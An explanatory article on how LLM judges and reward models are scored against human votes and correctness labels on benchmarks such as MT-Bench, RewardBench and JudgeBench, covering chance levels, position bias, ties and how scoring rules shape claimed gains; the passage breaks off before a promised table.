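# How LLM judges are scored against human preferences, and how to read claimed gains over earlier judges

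## What an LLM judge is and what a claim about its accuracy contains

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades the output of other language models. It either scores a single answer to a question or picks the better of two. Developers use judges to rank chatbots, to choose between versions of a product and to supply feedback during training. Because these uses depend on the judge's accuracy, researchers test the judges too. They collect pairs of answers for which a person or a check has already determined which is better, run the judge on every pair, and count how often it picks the better answer. Researchers usually present a new judge with this count and a claim that it beats the best earlier judge by a certain percentage.

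People use LLM judges partly because the alternatives are weak. Older automatic metrics count the words that an answer shares with a reference answer, but a request for a travel post about Hawaii has no reference answer. People can grade such a post, but Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, call human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly". LLM judges are faster and cheaper. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, paid about $12 per 1,000 judgments for GPT-6, with a typical wait of under two seconds, and about four cents per 1,000 for JEV, a service that returns label probabilities and no text. At these prices, judges have spread well beyond research. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) lists their use in test suites that block a software release when quality drops and in monitoring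 live applications.

The idea of using LLMs as judges dates from 2023, when *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?* (Chiang and Lee, 2023) gave language models the same instructions, texts and questions as human raters and found that the texts experts rated higher also got higher ratings from the models. Those early judges were general chatbots with a suitable prompt. By 2025 and 2026, researchers were training models specifically to judge. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning that rewards correct verdicts, and *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) tuned a small model to check single steps in the work of AI agents.

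### Three forms of judging

Zheng and colleagues distinguish three forms of LLM judge, which can also be combined. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. This suits fine distinctions between answers, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of chatbots. Six chatbots make 15 pairs per question, and twenty make 190.

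In single-answer grading, the judge sees one answer and gives it a score, for instance from 1 to 10. The amount of judging grows only in proportion to the number of chatbots. But two answers of slightly different quality may both get an 8, and the scores can shift when the developer changes the model behind the judge. Zangooei and colleagues use a yes-or-no version, in which the judge decides whether an answer meets one stated criterion.

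The third form, reference-guided grading, adds a trusted solution to the prompt. It helps most where the judge might get the problem wrong on its own. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten mathematics questions, each with two answers shown in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer as right in 14 of 20 trials. When they had GPT-4 solve each problem alone first and then put that solution in the prompt, the failures fell to 3 of 20. The drop is large, but ten questions is a tiny sample. Reference-guided grading also includes marking, as in *RealMath-Eval* (2026), where the judge scores a student's solution using a rubric and a reference answer.

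Most of the tests behind claims about judges use pairs of answers, whatever form the judge was built for. A judge built to score single answers can be tested this way by scoring each answer separately and counting the higher score as the winner. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 both compare pairs and score single answers. On first-turn questions, excluding ties, it agreed with 85% of the human votes with either method. Scoring produced more ties, so its figure is based on 739 votes, compared with 859 for pairwise comparison. Pair tests also check only the order of the two answers, so a judge that gives 9 and 8 where a careful marker would give 4 and 3 still passes.

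### Reward models and why they take the same test

A reward model is a model trained to give an answer a numerical score. Its main use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the score tells a chatbot under training which of its answers to produce more often. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, describe the usual recipe. Developers take a copy of a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it on pairs in which people chose one answer and rejected the other. If the two answers get scores *a* and *b*, the model's implied probability that a person prefers the first is

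exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)),

and training adjusts the scores until the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. Only the gap counts: scores of 2 and 1 imply a probability of about 73%, and so do scores of 12 and 11.

A standard reward model writes no explanation and follows no instructions about what to value. Its standards come from its training pairs, whereas a developer can change a judge's standards by rewriting the prompt. Both can still be used to steer training or select the best of several drafts. Both can also choose between two answers, which is about the most complicated task they share. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had reward models rank 32 answers at a time. They found that judges could not easily do this, so they added a set of simple pairs of answers to include both in one table.

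Neither kind scores higher on every test. Li and colleagues found that Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model of modest size, scored 94.0% to GPT-6's 92.5% on 1,500 pairs from Lambert and colleagues' RewardBench, but 71.1% to GPT-6's 93.1% on 350 harder pairs about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. In such comparisons, a strict rule about answer order can lower the score of a judge that reads both answers together, because its verdict may change with the order. The rule does not affect a reward model that scores each answer alone, since its verdict is the same in either order.

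### One test item from prompt to score

Zheng and colleagues print a complete item. A user asks what happens when the US central bank buys bonds, then asks for three examples of how this affects daily life. Answer A comes from LLaMA-13B, a model with no training as an assistant, and is three nearly identical lines about increasing the money supply. Answer B comes from Vicuna-13B, the same model after training on conversations, and explains effects on interest rates, inflation and employment.

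The judge, GPT-4, receives the conversation with both answers. The standard prompt instructs it to compare them, not to let their order or length influence the result, and to end with A, B, or C (for a tie) in double square brackets. GPT-4's output describes A as repetitive and B as more helpful, relevant and detailed, which is a verdict for B. In a test, a short program extracts only the bracketed letter.

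The judge's verdict is compared with the label, which is the vote of the person who rated this pair. If that person voted for B, the item counts as correct and scores one, even if the judge reached B through bad reasoning. If the person voted for A, the same output counts as an error and scores zero.

In another example from the same paper, a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which comes to $280. Answer A gives $115 and answer B gives $295. As the judge, GPT-4 picks B as correct and gives 295 as the sum of 100 + 90 + 90, although it gets 280 when given the question without the two answers. Whether the verdict for B is right depends on what it is compared with. A person might reasonably vote for B as the closer of the two, and the verdict would then match the label. A check against the true total would reject both answers, so the pair would have no winner.

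### Preference labels and reference labels

The bookshop item falls between two kinds of label. A preference label records which of two answers a person preferred, or that the person called them equal. A reference label comes from a check or from the way the pair was built. In the simplest case, one answer is correct and the other is wrong.

Frick and colleagues assembled both kinds. Their preference set holds 16,038 votes from 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better reply. For the correctness set, they had one model answer each question many times, checked the answers automatically (with unit tests for code, for example), and paired answers that passed with answers that failed. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues built the 350 pairs in *JudgeBench* (2024) on the same principle, which excludes cases like the bookshop bill.

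Tan and colleagues argue for reference labels on hard questions because raters short of time or expertise may vote for a wrong answer that is longer or more plausible. This argument holds for questions with a correct answer, but many requests have none. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed 19 judges two home-workout plans. All 19 found the second plan more specific, nearly all found the first more insightful, and they split 8 to 11 on which was better overall. The only label available for a pair like this is a vote, which reflects what one person cares about.

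Whether judges are scored against human votes or correctness can reverse their ranking. In figures that Whitehouse and colleagues compiled, GPT-4o matched 67.1% of the human votes in Frick and colleagues' preference set, and the larger J1 judge matched 66.3%. On the correctness set, J1 scored 72.9% and GPT-4o scored 57.6%.

### Accuracy and chance level

Accuracy, or raw agreement, is the number of items on which the judge's verdict matches the label, divided by the total number of items. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) defines it slightly more generally for reward models, counting an item as correct when the good answer scores higher than every rejected answer, however many there are. The measure is popular because it needs only labels, not a numerical measure of each answer's true quality. However, it counts a narrow win the same as a wide one, and it penalizes mistaking a superb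 answer for a dreadful one no more than misjudging a near tie.

An accuracy score means little without its chance level, the accuracy of random guessing. Chance is 50% with two options, 33% when a tie is a third option, and 25% when the judge must find the one good answer among four, as in most of *RewardBench 2* by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025). A score of 64% is therefore modest on pairs but respectable on sets of four. Zheng and colleagues report GPT-4's agreement with people as 66% with ties included and 85% without them. Most of that difference comes from the rise in chance level from 33% to 50%.

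### 224 against 245

This example is invented but typical. A research group tests a new judge on 350 answer pairs, and the judge is right on 245 of them, or 70%. The best earlier judge is right on 224, or 64%, so the group announces that its judge is better.

The set is as large as JudgeBench, where the scores would once have been good. Tan and colleagues measured 64.3% there for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best judges now score higher. Li and colleagues measured 93.1% for GPT-6, although they showed each pair once, while Tan and colleagues required consistent verdicts over two showings. Someone had to make at least seven choices to produce the two counts.

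- Which items? JEV equals GPT-6 on the RewardBench pairs, at 92.5% each, and trails it by more than 14 points on JudgeBench. A different 350 pairs could widen the gap of 21 or close it.
- Which labels? Whitehouse and colleagues put the larger J1 judge 1.7 points ahead of an earlier judge, EvalPlanner, on an average of two sets. The lead is 0.7 points on human votes and 2.7 on correctness.
- In what order did the judge see the answers, and did it see them once or twice? Many judges have a position bias, a tendency to favour the answer in one position. Whitehouse and colleagues used a single random order on three benchmarks and demanded the right verdict in both orders on two others.
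- What happened to ties? Frick and colleagues leave out pairs that the voter called equal. Tan and colleagues, whose pairs always have a winner, count a judge's repeated tie as an error. Outputs with no readable verdict need a rule too.
- Which statistic? The example uses accuracy. Another group might report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, and get a much smaller number from the same verdicts.
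- Which baseline judge, and who ran it? Tan and colleagues got 50.9% from GPT-4o with a bare prompt and 56.6% with a more elaborate one. That difference, with no new model involved, is nearly as large as the whole gain in the example.
- What kind of percentage? From 64% to 70% is 6 percentage points. It is also 21 more correct verdicts on top of 224, which a press release can call a 9.4% improvement.

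## Where the test items and their labels come from

Research groups usually test a new judge on a public benchmark instead of writing their own answer pairs, so they adopt other people's decisions about who writes the answers and what makes one answer better than another. Some benchmarks use preference labels and others use reference labels. A score of 70% means something different for each type of label, and scores also depend heavily on how easy the pairs are to judge.

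### Human votes

Zheng and colleagues wrote the 80 questions of MT-Bench, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. Every question has a follow-up. For example, the chatbot writes a travel post about Hawaii, then has to rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six chatbots, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, answered the questions, and 58 people compared the answers two at a time. Most were graduate students, paid about $35 an hour. They could skip up to five questions, and for some mathematics and reasoning questions they saw a reference solution.

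These labellers cast about 3,000 votes. In the first turn, 1,343 votes cover 821 answer pairs, an average of 1.6 per pair, so many labels are one person's opinion. Some of those opinions were weakly held. When labellers were shown that GPT-4's verdict differed from their vote, they were willing to switch in 34% of cases.

Zheng and colleagues took a larger and less controlled sample from Chatbot Arena, a website where unpaid visitors asked whatever they liked and voted on the answers. The site had gathered around 30,000 votes in one month. The sample contains 3,000 of them, cast from 2,114 IP addresses on answers by nine chatbots. The questions are ones people really ask, but nobody knows whether a given voter could tell a right answer from a wrong one.

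For *PandaLM*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) generated answers with five language models of about 7 billion parameters, all tuned on the same instructions. They hired three annotators from an annotation company, who labelled every pair of answers independently after training that covered clarity, conciseness and formality as well as correctness. Wang and colleagues then dropped the pairs on which the annotators disagreed widely, which cut the set from about 2,500 to 999. This improved the labels, and those that remain are very consistent. But Wang and colleagues report that the dropped pairs called for extra knowledge or hard-to-find information. A judge would probably have struggled with those pairs too, so dropping them also made the test easier.

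The chance level can also be misleading on the PandaLM set. The set keeps ties, so random guessing scores 33%. But the second answer wins in 472 of the 999 pairs, so a program that always picked the second answer would score 47.25%, 14 points above chance, without reading either answer. Wang and colleagues trained one version of their judge to give only verdicts, without reasons, and it got exactly the same score as that program would.

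In 2024, Frick and colleagues took the human half of their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), from Chatbot Arena. They sampled 50,000 votes so that 20 chatbots appeared equally often, then removed duplicates, personal data and harmful conversations, which left 16,038 votes. Only 55% of the prompts are in English. They chose popular, strong chatbots already trained on human feedback because they expected these chatbots' answers to be harder to tell apart. Because the website is still running, they can collect a new set at any time, with newer chatbots and items that no judge has seen.

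### Labels from construction and checks

In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) objected to using votes as the standard, because a vote often records a taste, such as a preference for longer answers, when neither answer is really better. As evidence they cited the low agreement between people on MT-Bench, 63% against a random baseline of 50%. But the 63% includes ties, for which the baseline is 33%. Without ties, the MT-Bench labellers agreed with each other 81% of the time, which still leaves a lot of disagreement in the labels.

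Their alternative, LLMBar, has 419 pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other does not. The first 100 come from existing preference data. They checked these by hand and edited or discarded any pair without an objectively better answer. They designed the other 319 to mislead the judge. For the largest group of these, they found a similar but different instruction for each original. A weak model answered the original, and a stronger writer, usually a better model, answered the similar one. The judge then compares the two answers, and the one that answers the wrong instruction is more polished.

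Zeng and colleagues filtered these candidates to keep only the hardest. They showed each pair to four judges based on ChatGPT, in both orders, and discarded it if most of the eight verdicts were right. They checked the remaining pairs by hand. Two authors who had not built the items agreed on 94% of a sample of 80 pairs from the whole set.

This filter can push a judge's score below the 50% expected by chance. GPT-4 with a simple prompt got 93.5% on the 100 ordinary pairs and 73.1% on the misleading ones. On the misleading pairs, judges based on ChatGPT fell below 50%, and two early reward models scored 31% and 38%. These scores don't mean that such judges are worse than chance in general, because the pairs were chosen for being ones that judges of that kind get wrong. The paper notes that the procedure is harder on ChatGPT than on other models. It also suggests that GPT-4 might have an advantage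 on 47 pairs in which it had written the bad answer, but the results show no sign of this. With the best prompt overall, GPT-4 did worse on those 47 than on any other group.

Much of LLMBar's influence comes through a larger collection. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, assembled 2,985 pairs, largely from existing datasets, in four sections:

- Chat (358 pairs) mostly sets a strong model's answer against a weak one's, such as GPT-4 Turbo against the small model Alpaca 7B. It also uses MT-Bench answers with a rating of 10 against answers with a rating of 1.
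- Chat Hard (456 pairs) is LLMBar plus 37 closer MT-Bench pairs.
- Safety (740 pairs) rewards refusing a dangerous request, and also rewards answering a harmless one that merely contains an alarming word.
- Reasoning (1,431 pairs) sets correct code against code with a bug in six programming languages, and reference solutions in mathematics against a model's wrong ones.

The headline figure is the average of the section scores, not the share of the 2,985 pairs that a model gets right. On average, one pair in Chat counts as much as four in Reasoning.

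In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) noted that when a strong model's answer is paired with a weak model's, a reward model can pick the right one by recognising the strong model's style, without judging the content. They therefore had GPT-4o write both answers for most of their 1,327 prompts. In one example, the correct answer explains Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, and the wrong one differs only in saying entanglement. A reward model gave the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, but gave 4.66 to a third version with the same error and a few extra words.

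For chat questions, Liu and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to insert factual errors into its own answers, and people then checked both versions. For code and mathematics, they sampled many answers and kept one that passed the tests and one that failed. GPT-4o also rewrote the answers so that each comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and other formatting. Each prompt therefore has nine comparisons between a correct and an incorrect answer, and either one may be the longer or more heavily formatted.

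In RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues changed both the questions and the format. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are unpublished requests from real chatbot users, and most come with four answers, only one of which is right. The labeling method depends on the subject. For 160 prompts with a precise constraint, such as answering without the letter u, a program checks the text. For 183 mathematics prompts, the authors took a majority vote over many answers and then verified every item. For 495 prompts, they produced the three wrong answers by slightly changing the request, and they checked the method but not each item.

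For the 475 factual prompts, two language models rated each answer as accurate or inaccurate, and Malik and colleagues kept an answer only if both models agreed, with spot checks by hand. A quarter of this benchmark's labels therefore come from LLM judges, and a high score on them mainly shows that a new judge agrees with two older ones.

Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original, partly because the questions are harder and partly because each item has four answers to choose from instead of two. Suppose a judge scores 90% on pairs. If it always picks the right answer on 80% of the items and picks at random on the rest, it will score 85% on sets of four. If instead it has a separate 90% chance of ranking the right answer above each of the three wrong ones, it will score 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. The new format alone could lower its score by 5 to 17 points.

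### How JudgeBench makes its pairs

The 350 pairs of JudgeBench start from hard questions with known answers. Tan and colleagues took university-level multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, reasoning and mathematics problems from LiveBench, and programming contest problems from LiveCodeBench.

1. One strong model, GPT-4o, answers each question several times, and a program checks every answer.
2. Questions stay in only if GPT-4o got them right at least once and wrong at least once. Of 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions, 347 qualified.
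3. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, reads the answers and decides whether each solution is correct, whatever its format. Where it disagrees with the program, the answer drops out. Otherwise some pairs would contain two correct solutions, one of them in the wrong format, and a judge could earn the point just by spotting the format.
4. A right answer and a wrong answer to the same question form a pair. After some random thinning to balance the subjects, 154 pairs test knowledge, 98 reasoning, 56 mathematics and 42 coding.

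The idea is that a model that gets a question right only some of the time will also have trouble telling its own good answers from its bad ones. Because the same model writes both answers, they also share a style. Their average lengths are almost equal, at 562 and 561 tokens (the word fragments that models process), so a judge gains nothing by simply preferring long answers.

When one model writes all the answers, the test is biased against that model as a judge. To measure this bias, Tan and colleagues built 270 more pairs from answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the original pairs, written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% and GPT-4o scored 56.6%. On the new pairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 44.8% and GPT-4o scored 53.9%. A capable judge can score below 50% because both sets require consistent verdicts over two showings. Either model could appear to be the better judge in a paper that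 reported only one set, depending on which set it was.

Tan and colleagues also had the models answer the underlying questions directly. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64.6%, both close to the model's score as a judge, so an overall JudgeBench score reflects a model's ability to solve hard problems nearly as much as its ability to judge. The match is weaker within subjects. In coding, Claude solved 88.1% of the problems but picked the right program in only 64.3% of the pairs.

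The correctness half of PPE works in a similar way, with four smaller models writing the answers, 32 per question. Frick and colleagues generally removed questions that a model answered correctly less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. This excludes very easy questions and multiple-choice questions where the few correct answers are probably lucky guesses.

| Test set | Makers | Size | Who wrote the answers | Where the label comes from | Chance level |
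|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Zheng and colleagues | 80 questions, about 3,000 votes | 6 chatbots | 58 labellers, mostly graduate students | 33% with ties, 50% without |
| Chatbot Arena sample | Zheng and colleagues | 3,000 votes | 9 chatbots | Website visitors | 33% with ties, 50% without |
| PandaLM test set | Wang and colleagues | 999 pairs | 5 small tuned models | 3 hired annotators | 33% |
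| PPE, preference | Frick and colleagues | 16,038 pairs | 20 chatbots | 6,120 website visitors | 50% |
| PPE, correctness | Frick and colleagues | 2,555 questions, 5 pairs each | 4 models | Automatic checks | 50% |
| LLMBar | Zeng and colleagues | 419 pairs | Models and people | Construction, checked by the authors | 50% |
| RewardBench | Lambert and colleagues | 2,985 pairs | Many models, some people | Construction and human verification | 50% |
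| RM-Bench | Liu and colleagues | 1,327 prompts, 9 comparisons each | Mostly GPT-4o | Automatic and human checks | 50% |
| RewardBench 2 | Malik and colleagues | 1,865 prompts | 20 models, some people | Programs, language models and manual checks | 25%, except 102 items with several right answers |
| JudgeBench | Tan and colleagues | 350 pairs | GPT-4o | Automatic checks | 50% for a single showing |

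### Preference against correctness

Tan and colleagues defend their choice of labels by arguing that an answer should first follow the instruction, then be correct, and only then have a pleasing style. If someone asks for the capital of Spain, "Barcelona" is a better reply than "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't attempt the question. "Madrid" is better than both, even if it is clumsily worded. Voters can easily apply these priorities to a simple question, but on a long proof or program they may choose by style instead. A judge that matched those votes perfectly would repeat the voters' mistakes.

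Zheng and colleagues had in effect made a similar concession by showing their labellers reference solutions for mathematics, although the labellers were graduate students, not a random crowd.

The objection to labeling answers by correctness is that people don't choose chatbots for their correctness. Frick and colleagues tested this directly. They used nine well-known reward models to pick good and bad answers from the output of one small chatbot, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then trained a copy of the chatbot on each model's picks and put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, where the test chatbots collected 12,190 votes. A reward model's accuracy on the human votes in PPE predicted its chatbot's popularity better than any of the correctness measures did. RewardBench scores were a worse predictor still, and among these top models a higher score went with a less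 popular chatbot.

JudgeBench does no better on this evidence. Tan and colleagues also report results for four of the nine reward models, so the two papers can be compared.

| Reward model | JudgeBench accuracy | Arena rating of the chatbot it trained |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 64.3% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63.4% | 1173 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.3% | 1176 |
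| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 59.4% | 1204 |

The model with the lowest JudgeBench score produced the most popular chatbot, whose lead is larger than the uncertainty in the ratings. The other three chatbots are too close to rank.

Four models is a small sample, and Frick and colleagues used only one small chatbot and one training method. When they corrected the Arena ratings for style, the human votes in PPE predicted the ratings slightly less well, while the correctness measures predicted them as well as before. Votes are good at predicting votes partly because both reward the same style. Malik and colleagues found that right-or-wrong items predict well for a different use, picking the best of several drafts, where models with high scores on RewardBench 2 did better. They too warn against choosing a reward model for training by its score alone, because the result depends on whether it belongs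 to the same model family as the chatbot.

So the two kinds of label are not interchangeable. A company that wants a popular chatbot has good reason to look at votes, while one that needs a judge to catch wrong proofs or faulty code should look at correctness labels.

This also makes "agreement with humans" the wrong name for many published scores. The name fits MT-Bench, the Arena samples, the PandaLM set and the preference half of PPE. It doesn't fit JudgeBench, where the labels mark the correct answer and nobody voted. If the 350 pairs in the invented example came from JudgeBench, the new judge's 70% would mean that it found the correct answer in 245 cases, but would not measure how often people share its preferences. LLMBar and RewardBench are in between, because people checked the labels, but against a stated standard rather than by voting for what they liked.

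### How the mix of items sets the score

A judge's score also depends on which answers are paired, even when the labels are fixed. Zheng and colleagues split their MT-Bench results by chatbot pair and compared GPT-4's verdicts with the human votes, leaving out ties. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when the chatbots were nearly equal in strength, and agreement rose to nearly 100% as the gap widened. The well-known overall figure of 85% is an average over these pairings, so it would have been lower without weak chatbots such as LLaMA-13B in the set.

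The same thing happened on Chatbot Arena over time. In the 2023 sample, GPT-4 agreed with 87% of the votes. On the PPE votes a year later, the newer GPT-4o agreed with only 67.7%, the best result of any single judge that Frick and colleagues tested. Agreement fell even though judges had not got worse, partly because the earlier sample included weak chatbots such as Dolly-12B, while PPE contains only strong ones. The treatment of ties also explains part of the drop, because the 87% covers only the 1,944 of 3,066 votes on which neither the voter nor GPT-4 ended up with a tie.

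The spread can be just as large within a single benchmark. Starling-RM-34B, a reward model in Lambert and colleagues' ranking, scored 96.9% on Chat and 57.2% on Chat Hard. RM-Bench isolates style as one cause of such gaps by varying it while keeping the questions and errors the same. The top reward models averaged around 70% over all nine style combinations. Skywork-Reward, one of the best, fell to 46.6%, worse than guessing, when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style.

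Easy items also shrink the gap between two judges' scores. In the invented example, the new judge is right on 245 of 350 pairs and the earlier one on 224, a gap of 6 percentage points. Both must be right on at least 119 of the same pairs, because 245 + 224 exceeds 350 by 119. If 100 of those pairs are removed, the new judge still has 21 more correct verdicts, but the scores become 145 and 124 out of 250, or 58.0% and 49.6%, and the gap grows to 8.4 points. If 150 pairs that both judges get right are instead added to the original 350, the same 21 verdicts make a gap of only 4.2 points.

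Weighting can have a similar effect without any change to the items. The final score on RewardBench 2 is an unweighted average of six subject scores, although the largest subject has 495 prompts and the smallest 102. The leading model in Malik and colleagues' table, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scores 84.1 by this method. It would score 88.7 if every prompt counted equally, because its best results are in two of the largest subjects.

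### Partial and specialised tests

Researchers often use only part of a benchmark under its full name. The judges in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) pick one answer out of four, so the experiments leave out Ties, the RewardBench 2 subject whose items have several right answers. Of the remaining 1,763 prompts, 500 are used to develop the guidance in the judge's prompt and 1,263 are used for the test. This design is reasonable and openly stated, but the results are not comparable with the public ranking. In Malik and colleagues' table, the first model leads the second by 2.0 points over all six subjects, and by 4.2 points without Ties.

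Labels are harder to get for tests in specialised fields, because qualified labellers are scarce and expensive. Wang and colleagues tested PandaLM on questions from a law school admission test and from two biomedical datasets. They were short of time, so they used GPT-4's verdicts as the correct labels. The larger PandaLM judge's score of 66.0% on the law questions therefore measures how often it agrees with GPT-4. It doesn't show how often a lawyer would agree with either model.

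More recent specialised tests tend to drop the pair format. In RealMath-Eval (2026), the judge marks one student's solution with a rubric. Zangooei and colleagues' small judge, also from 2026, checks single steps in AI agents' work. Tests like these can reveal a judge that ranks answers correctly but scores them all too high, which no test on pairs can do. They also need their own chance level, because if 80% of an agent's steps are sound, a judge that approves every step is right 80% of the time and never finds an error.

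## How order, ties and unreadable outputs decide the score

To calculate a judge's accuracy, a tester has to turn its text output into a mark of right or wrong for each pair of answers. The tester decides which answer the judge sees first, whether it sees the pair once or twice, how to combine two verdicts, and how to count ties and outputs with no clear verdict. If the judge gives scores, the tester also needs a rule for turning two scores into a winner. These decisions can change the measured accuracy by more than ten points and reverse the ranking of two judges, even when the judges and the labels stay the same.

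### Position bias

Zheng and colleagues describe a case where GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan. GPT-4 picked whichever answer came first, describing it as more detailed and as covering more topics.

"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" measured position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears, on pairs that were deliberately hard to tell apart. GPT-3.5 answered each first-turn MT-Bench question twice, and three judges compared the two very similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times on 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. Most of the reversals favoured whichever answer came first. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5's answers with those of the much weaker LLaMA-13B, its verdicts were consistent on 98.8% of the pairs, which suggests that verdicts flip mostly when the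 two answers are close in quality.

Current judges vary widely in how much the order of the answers affects them. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench pairs in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. A judge that favours the first answer on some pairs and the second on others can score zero on this measure. The flip rate, the share of pairs on which the verdict changes with the order, counts all of these reversals. Among the 16 judges for which Norman and colleagues measured it, the median was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench pairs. The researchers switched off the reasoning that several of these models normally write before a verdict, so the figures may differ in ordinary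 use.

The direction of the bias also varies, even for one model. In *BayesJudge* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's verdict depended on the order of the answers for 329 items from a summarization benchmark, and it favoured the second answer in 273 of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second answer in 794 of 908 such cases and the first in one. But in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a small study, GPT-4o-mini chose the first answer most of the time on 21 of 29 questions. A tester therefore can't correct for position bias with a fixed adjustment taken from another study.

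Repeating a test in the same order doesn't reveal whether a judge is sensitive to order. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) ran four small open models twice on 100 JudgeBench pairs. No verdict changed when the order stayed the same, but swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47 verdicts, depending on the model.

### Rules for one order or two

The worst choice is a fixed order that follows the labels. RewardBench lists the better answer first in every pair, so a judge that always picked the first answer would score 100% if the tester used the file as it stands. Researchers avoid this in several ways:

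- **One random order.** The judge sees each pair once, and a random draw decides which answer comes first. Norman and colleagues did this on RewardBench.
- **The average of two orders.** The judge sees each pair in both orders, and a pair that it gets right only once earns half a point. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, use this rule for 1,331 pairs of answers to legal tasks.
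- **Inconsistent verdicts as ties.** In Zheng and colleagues' first set-up, an answer wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders. A reversal becomes a tie, and a tie is correct if the human voter also chose a tie. Chance is 33%. Their second set-up keeps only the pairs on which both the judge and the voter have a winner, and chance is 50%.
- **Inconsistent verdicts as errors.** Tan and colleagues count a JudgeBench pair as correct if the judge picks the right answer in both orders, or picks it once and declares a tie once. Opposite verdicts and double ties are wrong.

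The last rule is a slightly lenient form of both-order accuracy, the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders. Some papers call it stable or consistent accuracy.

If there are no ties or unreadable outputs, simple formulas connect these rules. Let *r* be the share of pairs that a judge gets right in both orders and *f* the share on which its verdict flips. Then

both-order accuracy = *r*,

average accuracy = *r* + *f*/2,

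accuracy with the flips left out = *r* / (1 − *f*).

Tan and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter judge model from the company Skywork, which produced no ties and no unreadable outputs. It was right in both orders on 187 of the 350 pairs and changed its verdict with the order on 66. Its published score is 53.4% because only the 187 pairs count as correct. The score would be 62.9% if averaged over the two orders, or 65.8% if the 66 flipped pairs were left out. Judging each pair once in a random order would also give 62.9% on average, but each flipped pair would be equally likely to be counted right or wrong, which typically moves the total by about four verdicts, or just over one percentage point.

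The choice matters most when a judge is compared with a reward model that scores each answer separately. In *CLM-as-a-Judge*, Nandakishore (2026) measured a flip rate of 0.2% for one such model and 21.9% for a judge of the same size that reads both answers together. Skywork's reward model scored 62.3% on JudgeBench. It leads Skywork's judge of the same size by nearly nine points under Tan and colleagues' rule, but trails it by half a point if the two orders are averaged. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) warns that its judge's pairwise scores on RM-Bench are not directly comparable with reward models' scores.

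Chance level for both-order accuracy is only 25%, because a judge that guesses independently at each showing has to be right twice. A judge that always picks the first answer scores zero. Mistral-7B came close to doing this with a simple prompt, picking the first answer in 624 of 700 showings and scoring 7.4%. With a longer prompt, it declared a tie in 618 of 700 showings and scored 6.6%.

Tan and colleagues justify their strict rule by arguing that a judge with inconsistent verdicts is either guessing or unable to tell the answers apart. Shaik and colleagues' results partly support this. Their four models were right on 60–69% of the pairs where the verdict was stable and on 47–51% of those where it flipped. The second figure had to be near 50%, because a judge that flips is right in exactly one of the two orders. The higher accuracy on stable verdicts is more useful to know, because it means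 that leaving out the flips raises a judge's score.

*Tampered ML* (2026) gives evidence against treating a flip as a guess. Models had to tell an original machine-learning study design from a version with a planted flaw. When a model chose the original in only one order, Opus 4.7 checked whether the explanation for that correct choice identified the flaw. The explanation did so in 92.0% of these cases for Opus 4.6 and 75.7% for the weaker Haiku 4.5. This suggests that a score of zero for such pairs understates what the judge can detect, although the check relies on a language model's reading of the explanations.

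The right scoring rule depends on how people will use the judge. Someone who shows it each pair once, in random order, will get the average accuracy over the two orders. If they instead run both orders and send conflicting verdicts to a person, they need to know the judge's accuracy on pairs where the verdicts agree and the number of pairs where they conflict.

### How dropping ties turned 11 points into 3

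Zheng and colleagues' 2023 results on Chatbot Arena show how much the treatment of ties can affect a judge's score. The judges are long out of date, but they were all scored on nearly the same 3,000 votes, and the paper gives the number of votes behind each percentage. The table shows each judge's agreement with the human voters.

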